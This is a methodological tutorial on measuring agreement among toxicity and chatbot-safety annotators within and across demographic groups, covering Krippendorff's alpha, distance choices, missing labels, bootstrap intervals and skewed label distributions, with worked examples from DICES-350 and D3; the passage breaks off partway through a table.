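# Measuring agreement among toxicity and safety annotators, within and across groups

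## Annotators, groups and the kinds of disagreement

Toxicity and safety annotators, whom many papers call raters, read comments, chatbot replies or other content and record whether each piece, called an item, is toxic, offensive or unsafe. Developers use the labels to train the filters that moderate online discussion and to check how chatbots behave. Annotators disagree a lot, sometimes because someone clicked the wrong button and sometimes because they hold different, considered views of what an insult is. If those views vary with age, gender, region or politics, a project's labels depend on whom it hired. Measuring agreement within and between groups of annotators is a way to check for this.

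### The data table

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2024), a framework for analysing disagreement between groups, describes the data in a form that fits almost any annotation project. One table has a row for each item and a column for each annotator, and each cell holds that annotator's label for that item. Another table lists the annotators with whatever the project recorded about them, such as gender, age band or region. A group is a set of annotators who share a recorded attribute or a combination of attributes, such as women from North America. To study a group, the analyst selects its members' columns from the label table.

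An annotator's response to an item can be a yes or no, a point on a scale, or a list of answers, and analysts usually simplify it before they calculate anything. In DICES-350, annotators answered 16 safety questions about each of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke unsafe replies from a chatbot. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, counted a conversation as unsafe if an annotator answered "yes" to any question. In D3, people from eight world regions rated the offensiveness of social media comments from 1 to 5, and Prabhakaran and colleagues treated 3 or more as offensive. These choices create some disagreements and hide others. With the cutoff at 3, ratings of 2 and 3 count as disagreement, while ratings of 3 and 5 count as agreement. Two annotators who called a chatbot conversation unsafe for unrelated reasons also count as agreeing.

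Most annotators see only a small part of the items, so many cells in the table of ratings are usually empty. These gaps do little harm if they are random, but they aren't always. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) let annotators answer that they did not understand a comment, then dropped those answers from its main analyses. North American annotators gave this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% for annotators from Sub-Saharan Africa, so the cleaned table is missing more of the North American annotators' reactions.

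### Four causes of disagreement

Researchers have proposed many lists of the causes of disagreement. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) sorts them into differences between annotators, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and true randomness. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) lists ambiguity in the task, ambiguity in the input and the annotator's own attitude. For measurement, it helps to divide the causes into four types by the pattern each leaves in the table: slips and inattention, items that are ambiguous for everyone, differences in strictness, and views that people share inside a group but not outside it. Vague instructions have no pattern of their own because they act through two of these types, making more items ambiguous and leaving each annotator to choose a threshold.

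Slips are scattered across the table of labels, and most would fall elsewhere if the same people repeated the job. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tweet reading "In a singular voice, art across the world..", which somebody labelled offensive. It is hard to tell how common slips are. In that study, a linguist read 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had disagreed, assigned a main cause to each disagreement, and attributed only 12 to sloppy annotation. But the project that collected the labels had already screened its workers strictly, and a reader can spot a slip only when the label is absurd, because a careless click on a borderline tweet looks like a difference of opinion.

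Asking annotators about their disagreements turns up more errors. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three annotators revisit 47 English Reddit comments that all three had judged to carry a toxic implication, and explain any differences in how they had described it. The annotators had agreed on whether the implication was negative, neutral or positive for 55% of the comments and disagreed because of errors for another 21%, so mistakes caused nearly half the disagreements on that question. Errors caused disagreement about whether the implication concerned the past, present or future for only 4% of comments, and the annotators accepted most of the remaining differences on that question as defensible readings. They were judging their own work, which may have made them lenient.

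Filters catch only some careless annotators. D3 mixed five plainly inoffensive comments into each person's batch and removed anyone who failed on any of them. This removes most people who click at random, but someone who chose "not offensive at all" forty times in a row would pass.

Some disagreement comes from ambiguity in particular items. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* mentions the reclaimed slur, which a reader cannot judge without knowing who wrote it. Sandri and colleagues found tweets that depended on sarcasm or metaphor, and others taken out of a thread, such as "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:". A new set of annotators will probably disagree about such items too, but there is no reason for the same kind of person to choose the same label each time. One annotator may even read an item differently on another day. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on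 annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Unreliability is variation that would not recur if the same or similar people labelled the items again, and both slips and ambiguous items contribute to it. *Consistency is Key* (2023) therefore recommends measuring each annotator's agreement with themselves alongside their agreement with others.

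Strictness belongs to columns. Two annotators can rank a set of comments in exactly the same order, from mildest to worst, and still disagree about where "toxic" begins. They will then agree on the extremes and differ in the middle, always in the same direction. Rasch models, which come from educational testing, give this threshold a number of its own. For a single yes-or-no question the model reduces to

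$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - \alpha$$

where $p$ is the probability that the annotator calls the comment hateful, $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, and $\alpha$ is the annotator's threshold. Take a comment with $\theta = 1$. An annotator with $\alpha = 0$ calls it hateful with probability 0.73, and an annotator with $\alpha = 2$ does so with probability 0.27. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) fitted a fuller version, with extra terms for the survey question and the point on the scale, to labels for online comments.

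Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, call $\alpha$ "severity", but in their usage a more severe annotator is *less* likely to label a comment as hateful, which is the opposite of strictness in the everyday sense. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) uses the everyday direction and calls the quantity an annotator's "tendency" to give hate labels, a term that assumes nothing about which labels are correct. That study also, sensibly, estimated tendency separately for comments about each of eight social groups, because a person may be quick to see hate against one group and slow to see it against another. When an annotator's strictness varies in this way, it looks more like a point of view than a single trait.

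The remaining kind of disagreement is the shared view, where members of a group repeatedly side with one another against people outside it. Evidence for a shared view has to come from many items taken together, because individual items can easily seem to show one by chance. For example, Davani and colleagues list the D3 comments that divided the regions most, including one that blames feminism for transgender athletes. Majorities in the Arab, Latin American, North American and Oceanian pools called it offensive, while majorities in the pools from Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian cultural sphere and the Sinosphere did not. But D3 guaranteed only three annotators per region for each item, so one person can change a region's majority, and these were the most divided comments out of 4,554. A few comments would divide the regions this much even if region made no difference.

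Evidence that annotators' backgrounds drive disagreement also has to come from data about the annotators. Sandri and colleagues put 1,699 of their 2,574 tweets, about two thirds, under "subjectivity", against 503 for ambiguity and 360 for missing information. These counts are not strong evidence that people's backgrounds drive disagreement about offensive language, because the linguist who assigned the causes worked from the text and filed a tweet under personal bias when its topic was divisive. Nobody checked whether the annotators who split over a tweet about Trump had different politics. Xu and Jurgens similarly object that the scheme leaves the annotator's identity to be inferred from the item. Around 40% of the tweets also received more than one cause, and most real disagreements probably have more than one.

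### What a majority vote throws away

The usual way to combine several labels into one is to take the most common. This majority vote treats every outvoted label as a mistake, whatever the reason for the disagreement. That is right for slips, but it also gives ambiguous items a definite label when they have no clear answer. When annotators differ in strictness, the vote sets the threshold at the middle of that particular pool. A view shared only by a small group is lost. DICES-350 has 22 Latine annotators among the 104 whose labels count, and if all 22 called a conversation unsafe while everyone else called it safe, the vote would be 82 to 22 for safe.

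The remedies also differ. More labels per item, or more careful annotators, will reduce the effect of slips. Ambiguous items need context or clearer instructions, and a worked definition of the threshold can reduce differences in strictness (D3 gave half its participants a definition of extremely offensive language and let the other half use their own). None of these remedies is likely to remove a disagreement between groups who understand the comment. More labels from the same mix of people will only measure their division more precisely, and somebody has to decide whose judgement the label should represent. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction between noise that a project should resolve and signal that it should preserve.

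*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) attributes the distinction between random variation and systematic disagreement to the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff. The two are easy to confuse when the only figure available is how often people disagreed. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that offensive-language items with low agreement still helped to train classifiers, and concluded that their labels are not random. That is a good reason to keep these items, but it does not show whether the pattern in their labels comes from a particular group of annotators.

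### Two labelling designs

What an analyst can calculate depends on which cells are full. In DICES-350 all of them are. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States, and every one of them labelled all 350 conversations, where most projects collect three to five labels per conversation. They then removed 19 annotators, for instance for working suspiciously fast or for giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. (A person who sincerely found nothing unsafe would have gone out with the careless ones. Aroyo and colleagues say themselves that separating sincere belief from noise needs more work.)

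A full table lets researchers compare any two annotators on the same 350 conversations. They can calculate agreement within any group and between any two groups, estimate each person's strictness from a common set of items, and see how a group's labels spread on a single conversation. They can also discard labels at random to see what a project with fewer labels would have found. The drawbacks are that there are few items and that combining attributes leaves very few people in some groups. The 104 annotators include four multiracial women and two white millennials, and a figure for a group of two describes those two people rather than the wider population.

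D3 spreads the work much more thinly. Its 4,309 annotators each labelled 35 comments, not counting the control questions, and the dataset holds 150,702 labels. A table of every annotator against every comment would have more than 19 million cells, over 99% of them empty. But everyone assigned to a batch of 35 comments labelled the whole batch, so pairs of annotators within a batch can be compared directly. Each comment has labels from at least three people in every region, and at least 24 in all. Pooling the pairs from all the batches gives agreement within and between regions, across far more varied content than DICES-350 offers. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) used a similar design with few labels per group, collecting five from each of three annotator pools for each of 25,500 comments.

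In a design like D3's, a region's opinion of any one comment is hard to estimate because only a handful of people from that region label it, as with the comment about transgender athletes. An annotator's strictness is also hard to measure, because someone who gives many "offensive" labels may be strict or may have drawn an unpleasant batch, and nobody labelled two batches. Having many annotators label the same comments would help separate these explanations. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Sachdeva and Boudol analyse, has 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators, but 70 of its comments have more than 200 annotations each, and these served as the foundation for its measurement scale.

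### A running example

A small invented dataset can show what the different measures respond to. Two annotators from group A and two from group B label 20 comments as toxic (1) or not toxic (0). The example has two versions of these labels.

| Comment | Version 1: A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Version 2: A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
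| 8–14 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both versions the annotators agree unanimously on 14 comments, seven toxic and seven not, and split two against two on the other six. In version 1 every split is between the groups. Group A finds comments 15 to 17 toxic and group B does not, while the reverse is true for comments 18 to 20. In version 2 only comments 15 and 16 divide the groups, one in each direction, and each group is split internally on the remaining four. Version 2 matches what chance would give, because there are six ways to choose which two of four people say "toxic", two of which put a whole group on one side, and each of the six occurs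 exactly once.

Every annotator calls ten comments toxic in both versions, so strictness doesn't affect the comparison. Each comment also gets the same number of toxic votes in both versions, so a majority vote labels seven comments toxic and seven not toxic, and ties on six, in each version.

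## How to calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a pool and for each group

In both versions of the 20-comment example, a pair of annotators disagrees about a comment one time in five. That figure means little alone, because people labelling at random would also agree fairly often. Krippendorff's alpha, which came out of content analysis, compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

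$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if the labels had nothing to do with the items. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as chance, and negative when they do worse than that. The comparison with chance can matter a lot. In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers called Meg and Owen agree on six items out of ten, which sounds respectable, and alpha is 0.095.

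### The calculation on 20 comments

Each comment has four labels, which make six pairs. On the 14 unanimous comments no pair disagrees. On each of the six comments that split two against two, four of the six pairs disagree, a share of 0.667. Observed disagreement is the average of these shares, with each comment weighted by its number of labels:

$$D_o = \frac{\sum_u m_u d_u}{\sum_u m_u} = \frac{14 \times 4 \times 0 + 6 \times 4 \times 0.667}{80} = 0.200$$

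Here $m_u$ is the number of labels on comment $u$ and $d_u$ is the share of its pairs that disagree. (Krippendorff writes this differently, dividing each item's count of pairs by $m_u - 1$, but the result is the same.)

For the chance term, forget which comment each label came from and put all 80 in one bag. Half of them are "toxic". Draw one label, and 40 of the remaining 79 are of the opposite kind, so

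$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 40 \times 40}{80 \times 79} = 0.506$$

and alpha is $1 - 0.200/0.506 = 0.605$.

The calculation uses only the number of "toxic" and "not toxic" labels on each comment, not who gave them. Those numbers are the same in both versions, so alpha is 0.605 in both.

*Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) interprets alpha, when disagreement is measured by squared differences, as an estimate of the share of variation in labels that comes from differences between items. The rest comes from differences between labels on the same item. This interpretation also works roughly for yes-or-no labels, where a squared difference is always 0 or 1. In the example, about 60% of the variation comes from differences between comments. Alpha doesn't distinguish among the possible causes of the other 40%, such as slips, ambiguity, strictness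 or a split between groups.

### Alpha inside each group

To get within-group agreement, we keep only one group's columns and repeat the whole calculation, including the chance term. In version 1, A1 and A2 never disagree, so observed disagreement is 0 and alpha is 1.00. Group B also has an observed disagreement of 0 and an alpha of 1.00.

In version 2, A1 and A2 disagree on four of the 20 comments (17 to 20), so $D_o$ is 0.200. Of their 40 labels, 20 are "toxic", so $D_e$ is $20/39 = 0.513$ and alpha is 0.61. Group B has the same alpha. It differs slightly from the pooled 0.605 only because $D_e$ is calculated from 40 labels instead of 80.

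So the group alphas show a difference that the pooled alpha doesn't. But you need both to see the split in version 1, because the within-group alphas would also be 1.00 if all four annotators agreed about everything. Agreement between groups has to be measured separately.

Alpha usually differs by only a few hundredths between real groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated alpha for each racial or ethnic group in DICES-350 and got values from 0.145, for both Asian and White annotators, to 0.215, for Latine annotators. Alpha was 0.187 for men and 0.160 for women.

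Alpha averages disagreement over pairs of ratings, so adding annotators of the same kind makes the figure steadier without lowering it. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, list independence from the number of observers among its advantages. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore seem wrong to suggest that alpha may come out low in DICES-350 partly because large groups contain many more pairs, and so more disagreements to count.

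### Distances for a harm scale

On a 5-point scale of offensiveness, the analyst has to decide whether a disagreement between 1 and 5 is worse than one between 4 and 5, and by how much. Yes-or-no labels don't require this decision because they can differ in only one way. The analyst sets a distance $\delta^2$ between each pair of values, then averages these distances in both $D_o$ and $D_e$ instead of counting mismatches.

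The nominal distance is 1 for any two different values, so 1 against 5 counts the same as 4 against 5. The interval distance is the squared difference $(c-k)^2$, which makes 1 against 5 sixteen times as large as 4 against 5. The ordinal distance depends on how many labels in the data lie between the two values:

$$\delta^2_{ck} = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

where $n_g$ is the number of labels with value $g$. The ordinal distance avoids assuming that the steps of the scale are equal, but it can behave oddly on harm data, where most labels sit at the mild end. Suppose 100 labels consist of 50 ones, 20 twos, 15 threes, 10 fours and 5 fives. The distance between 1 and 2 is then $35^2$, or 1,225, and the distance between 4 and 5 is $7.5^2$, about 56. A quibble over whether a comment is slightly offensive counts about 22 times as much as one over whether it is extremely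 offensive. The distances also come from whatever labels go into the calculation, so two groups that use the scale differently get different rulers. The interval distance is easier to defend for comparing groups, because it at least stays fixed.

The choice of distance function can change alpha a lot. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a 4-point scale, and alpha was 0.48 with nominal distance and 0.76 with either ordinal or interval distance. Most disagreements were one point apart, which nominal distance counts as total disagreement.

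Cutting a scale into "toxic" and "not toxic" is another choice of distance, in which two ratings are 0 apart if they fall on the same side of the cut and 1 apart if they fall on opposite sides. In two invented sets of six comments, two people rate each comment from 1 to 5. Set P has the rating pairs 1–1, 2–3, 2–3, 3–2, 3–2 and 5–5. Set Q has 1–2, 1–2, 2–1, 3–5, 5–3 and 3–5.

| Treatment of the ratings | Alpha, set P | Alpha, set Q |
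|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.15 | −0.22 |
| Ordinal | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Interval | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Cut: 3 or more is toxic | −0.22 | 1.00 |

The annotators in set P never differ by more than a point, but cutting the scale makes their agreement look worse than chance because every disagreement straddles the cut. In set Q, the annotators never give the same rating, yet their agreement looks perfect after the cut because their ratings of each item fall on the same side. These examples are contrived. In real data, the effect depends on how many items sit near the cut and whether a group's ratings tend to bunch there. A cut makes sense when the labels will feed a decision to remove a comment or leave it up. Even then, it is worth recalculating alpha with the cut one point higher and one point lower to see whether the groups keep their order.

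### Missing and "unsure" labels

Alpha can be calculated even when some labels are missing. Each item contributes the pairs of labels it has, weighted by its number of labels. If A1 had skipped comment 15 in version 1, the comment would have one "toxic" label and two "not toxic" labels. Two of the three pairs would disagree, the same share as before, but the comment's weight would fall from four to three. Pooled alpha would rise from 0.605 to 0.617.

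An item with only one label has no pairs, so Krippendorff drops it from both the observed and the expected disagreement. This matters more for groups than for pools. Without A1's label, comment 15 still counts towards the pooled alpha but not group A's, because A2's label has no other label in the group to pair with. D3's minimum of three annotators per region prevents this in its regional alphas. Splitting the regions further by age will leave some cells with one label or none for some comments, so the alphas for different cells will describe different sets of comments.

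"Unsure" ratings are harder to handle. Prabhakaran and colleagues kept "unsure" as a third category in DICES-350, between "safe" and "unsafe". Nominal distance then treats "unsure" as being as far from "safe" as "unsafe" is, and counts two unsure annotators as agreeing. Counting them as agreeing can inflate alpha. *Inter-Coder Agreement*, an online course text, repeats Krippendorff's example of two coders who both answer "don't know" on 80 of 86 cases. Alpha is 0.686, although they could agree on a substantive answer in only the other six cases. Treating "unsure" as missing removes this problem but brings back the one in D3, where annotators in some regions gave up on comments more often than those in others. It is probably better to calculate alpha both ways and report both values if they differ.

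### Interchangeable annotators

Alpha treats annotators as interchangeable, as do Scott's pi for two annotators and Fleiss's kappa for many. Artstein and Poesio note in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* that Fleiss's kappa, despite its name, generalizes Scott's pi and not Cohen's kappa. Alpha, pi and Fleiss's kappa all calculate the chance term from the annotators' pooled labels, and they barely differ when the labels are yes-or-no and none are missing. Fleiss's kappa for the 20 comments is 0.600. Cohen's kappa calculates the chance term from each annotator's labels separately. Suppose one annotator calls 14 of 20 comments toxic and another calls only six toxic, all of them among the first annotator's 14. Cohen's kappa is 0.31 and alpha is 0.22, because alpha counts the difference in strictness as disagreement, while Cohen's kappa includes part of it in the chance term.

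Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own label distribution. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a fault, since two coders who differ consistently have still failed to produce the same data. Craggs and McGee Wood, in *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes*, likewise accept for reliability studies only coefficients that assume one label distribution for all coders. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, chose alpha for German tweets about refugees because, they say, it makes no allowance for coders' individual leanings.

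For toxicity labels, though, whether annotators are interchangeable is often in dispute. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) assumes they are interchangeable within a pool, where each crowd worker gives only a few labels, but drops that assumption when comparing pools. This is a reasonable working rule, but a group containing both strict and lenient people will get a low alpha even if its members rank the comments identically.

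It also helps to check how the software calculates alpha. Prabhakaran and colleagues say the chance term in their alpha holds each annotator's label frequencies fixed, which is closer to Cohen's baseline than to Krippendorff's, which pools the labels from all annotators.

### An interval for alpha

The alpha of 0.605 in the example depends heavily on six split comments, and a different sample of 20 comments might have contained three or nine. Analysts usually calculate an interval around alpha with a bootstrap. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and recalculate alpha. They repeat this thousands of times and use the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Its width depends on what the analyst resamples.

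Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, draws pairs of labels and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. The example has 120 pairs, of which 24 disagree. If the draws are independent, a resample will usually contain between 16 and 33 disagreeing pairs, which puts alpha between about 0.46 and 0.74. If we draw whole comments instead, a resample of 20 will usually contain between two and ten split comments, which puts alpha between about 0.34 and 0.87. This interval is nearly twice as wide, but it better reflects the uncertainty, because the four disagreeing pairs on a split comment aren't four separate pieces of evidence. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which describes an R package for calculating the coefficient, tested Krippendorff's procedure on simulated data and found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 74%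 of the time.

Drawing whole items can still produce intervals that are too narrow. *krippendorffsalpha* also kept the expected disagreement fixed, and reported good results. A year later Hughes found that this method gives intervals that are far too narrow unless alpha is small. Recalculating the expected disagreement in every resample helps a lot, but with few items the intervals are still too narrow, because duplicated items make the resamples vary less than real data would. Hughes recommends a jackknife, which leaves out one piece of the data at a time, together with a different estimate of alpha, since the standard one tends to be too low when there are few items. The shortfall reached nearly 10% with 16 items and four annotators, and about 30% with four items and 16 annotators. His simulations used 64 normally distributed scores, so the exact figures won't apply to toxicity labels.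 The bias should be negligible for the 350 conversations in DICES-350, but it could matter when alpha is calculated separately for each 35-comment batch of D3.

For a claim about a group, a bigger problem than any of these is that redrawing comments only shows how far alpha might move if the same people labelled other comments. To learn how far it might move with other members of the group, one has to draw annotators. In version 1, each group's alpha is 1.00 and stays 1.00 however many times one redraws the comments. (Krippendorff lists $\alpha = 1$ among the cases where bootstrapping does not apply.) An interval of zero width would be absurd here, since group A has only two people, and a third member might disagree with both.

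A statement about women or Latine annotators in general needs to account for variance over both items and annotators. Real Statistics' *Standard Error for Krippendorff's Alpha* calculates the two variances separately and adds them, assuming they are independent. The study design affects which variance is larger. Ross and colleagues calculated alpha for a group of 25 people and another of 31, but everyone labelled the same 20 tweets, so the choice of tweets may well have affected alpha more than the choice of people.

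Drawing annotators with replacement can put the same person in a resample twice, and that person will agree perfectly with their own copy. In a group of 22, about one pair in 22 will match an annotator with themselves. For the Latine annotators in DICES-350, this would raise alpha from 0.215 to about 0.25, and the increase is half the gap between them and the groups with the lowest alpha. The analyst can avoid this by leaving such pairs out or by using a jackknife that removes one annotator at a time. Drawing single labels can cause a similar problem. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) resamples individual annotation records, and with three labels per item, a third of the pairs in a resample would match a label with itself if the software kept both copies.

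When two groups have labelled the same items, their alphas should be calculated on the same draws of items. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) does this to compare a group of human annotators with versions of the group in which a language model replaces one person. In each of about 300 rounds, it draws one set of items and calculates every group's alpha on that set. If a draw contains unusually many hard-to-judge comments, all the alphas fall together, and the effect largely cancels out of the difference between them. The reported interval should be for that difference. Checking whether the groups' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute, since groups can differ reliably even when those intervals overlap.

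Each D3 annotator worked on only one batch, so the analyst can resample comments and annotators together by drawing whole batches, of which there are about 130. DICES-350 has no such batches, so the analyst has to resample items and annotators separately.

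## What a low alpha does and does not show in toxicity and safety labels

Agreement in DICES-350 is very low by the usual standards. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 for content analysis, or about 0.67 where some uncertainty is acceptable, but alpha did not exceed 0.215 within any racial or ethnic group in DICES-350. Agreement is little better for other toxicity labels. Wong and colleagues give a range of 0.2 to 0.4 for judgements of toxicity in online discussions. Whether such figures amount to a failure depends on what the cut-offs were for.

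### The purpose of the cut-offs

Content analysts turn texts into data by having coders apply written instructions. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to the agreement measures in a text-coding program, Krippendorff explains that coders should be freely replaceable. A high alpha is evidence that other people could follow the same instructions and produce the same data. Good instructions protect the data from what he calls irrelevant influences, including ambiguous wording, unequal qualifications and "uncommon prejudices".

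A company that wants annotators to apply its content policy can reasonably require an alpha of 0.80. That threshold makes less sense for a researcher studying whether women and men see insults differently, because the study is about the annotators' backgrounds. In that study, a low alpha shows that the annotators weren't interchangeable, which the researcher may already have suspected.

The other familiar standard is a set of names Landis and Koch published in 1977 for ranges of kappa. Values below 0 are "poor", values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". The names are best known from medical diagnosis. They describe agreement and don't set a requirement, but Wong and colleagues say journals typically expect at least 0.6, roughly where "substantial" begins.

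Band names such as "slight" and "fair" make small differences in alpha look like differences in kind. In DICES-350, Latine annotators have "fair" agreement at 0.215, while men have "slight" agreement at 0.187. The analyst's choice of distance can also move a result into a different band. Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper ratings have "moderate" agreement with nominal distance, but the same ratings have "substantial" agreement with interval distance.

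### When toxic comments are rare

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments and agree on 90 of them. Their alpha depends heavily on how many of the labels are "toxic".

| | Both say toxic | Both say not toxic | Split | Toxic labels (of 200) | $D_o$ | $D_e$ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 45 | 45 | 10 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.503 | 0.80 |
| Skewed set | 5 | 85 | 10 | 20 | 0.100 | 0.181 | 0.45 |

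Only the chance term differs between the two sets. Two people who rarely say "toxic" will usually agree on "not toxic" even if they label at random. Cohen's kappa behaves the same way, and statisticians call high agreement with a low coefficient the kappa paradox.

There is a good case that 0.45 is the right answer. If the ten splits fall evenly, each annotator in the skewed set calls ten comments toxic, and the other agrees on only five of them. In the balanced set, each calls 50 comments toxic, and the other agrees on 45. When toxic comments are rare, alpha is close to the share of one annotator's toxic labels that the other confirms, which matters a lot to anyone trying to find toxic comments. Artstein, in a handbook chapter on annotation, gives an extreme example from a biology text of more than 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which belong to passages about the renaming of genes.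 If two annotators each marked 200 words or symbols with no overlap, they would still agree on about 98% of the text, but their alpha would be about −0.01.

Checco, Roitero and colleagues (2017), in *Let's Agree to Disagree*, object to this kind of chance correction for crowdsourced labels. They argue that alpha conflates agreement between annotators with the reliability of the data. In one of their examples, two annotators agree on 99 items out of 100. In toxicity terms, both call 98 comments not toxic and one toxic, and they split on the last, which gives an alpha of 0.66. If both had also called the comment they agreed was toxic "not toxic", they would still agree on 99 comments, but alpha would be 0.

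A coefficient that can fall so far because of one comment is a poor summary of the other 99. The sample is also part of the problem, because it has at most two comments that any annotator called toxic. That is too few for any coefficient to show whether these annotators recognise toxicity. Having them label more comments that are likely to be toxic would fix this, but alpha would then describe the enriched sample.

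In another example from Checco and colleagues, five people label two comments. Four people call both comments "not toxic", the fifth calls both "toxic", and alpha is −0.125. If everyone's label on the second comment is reversed, alpha is 0.28. The paper presents this as the effect of asking the question the other way round, which is not quite right, because reversing the question for both comments would leave alpha at −0.125. Reversing it for only one creates different data, in which four of the five people think the first comment is not toxic and the second is. Alpha rises because the labels now help to distinguish the comments.

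Checco and colleagues propose a different measure, $\Phi$. Their method fits a curve to each item's ratings. The curve's centre can differ between items, but all items share one spread, which the method converts into a number between −1 and 1. $\Phi$ has no chance term, so a large number of harmless comments can't lower it. They recommend at least five annotators per item and a scale of at least five points, and concede that percent agreement or Cohen's kappa may suit yes-or-no labels better. $\Phi$ can overstate agreement on such labels. In their tests, it was 0.73 for two people who answered 60 yes-or-no questions at random.

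Other coefficients keep a chance term but make it less sensitive to skew. Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, favour the Brennan–Prediger coefficient and Gwet's AC2. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient sets chance agreement at one half for any yes-or-no question, so the coefficient is 0.80 for both sets of 100 comments. Gwet's coefficient is 0.80 for the balanced set and 0.88 for the skewed one. The drawback of this stability is that Artstein's two annotators, who never marked the same word, would get a Brennan–Prediger coefficient of 0.96.

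The dispute continues. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes a growing number of complaints since 2013 about paradoxes in kappa and alpha, and cites a comparison in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different results on the same datasets. Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "intercoder reliability", which *Do not force agreement* (2016) accuses Krippendorff of arbitrarily redefining after he had once treated it as a synonym for intercoder agreement. Researchers who want to know how often two people give the same label can report percent agreement and say so. Alpha is the better guide to whether people can pick out the toxic comments, and it should be reported with the share of labels that are "toxic".

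The share of comments labeled toxic matters even more when comparing groups. Suppose two annotators from one group each call 10% of comments toxic, two from another group each call 30% toxic, and each pair agrees on 90 comments out of 100. The first pair's alpha is 0.45 and the second's is 0.76. The second pair confirm each other's "toxic" labels more often, but perhaps only because they have a lower threshold for calling a comment toxic. Their higher alpha therefore doesn't establish that their group has a more definite idea of toxicity.

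### What the annotators had to judge

Agreement also depends on the instructions, but giving annotators a definition doesn't always improve it. In an early experiment, Ross and colleagues showed 25 people Twitter's definition of hateful conduct, at the start and above every tweet, and gave another 31 people no definition. Both groups decided whether each of 20 tweets was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, then rated its offensiveness from 1 to 6. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and it wasn't consistently higher for the group that saw the definition. The definition did change people's answers, since those who saw it wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% in the other group. The researchers, who knew the existing definitions of hate speech, had also labelled 541 tweets themselves, with an alpha of only 0.38.

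Yet the two groups saw the tweets in much the same way on average. For each tweet, Ross and colleagues took the percentage of people in each group who called it hate speech, and the two sets of percentages had a correlation of 0.895. This is less surprising than it looks. The Spearman–Brown formula, from psychological testing, gives the reliability of an average of $k$ labels:

$$R_k = \frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

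The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no labels. With 25 or 31 people and an alpha between 0.18 and 0.29, it gives a reliability between 0.85 and 0.93. If the groups judged the tweets alike apart from noise, their percentages should correlate at about 0.86 to 0.92, and the observed correlation is in that range. Twenty tweets are too few to rule out that the definition had some real effect on which tweets people objected to.

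The average of 25 people's labels is a good guide to the average of 31 other people's, even though one person's label can be a poor guide to another's. The 22 Latine annotators in DICES-350 have a low alpha, but the percentage of them who call a conversation unsafe has a reliability of about 0.86. With only five annotators, the same alpha would give a reliability of 0.58. Ross and colleagues rightly add that averaging doesn't make the original labels more reliable. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias that the whole pool shares.

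Detailed rules can change agreement far more than a short definition does. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 UK crowd workers into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group had different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
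|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
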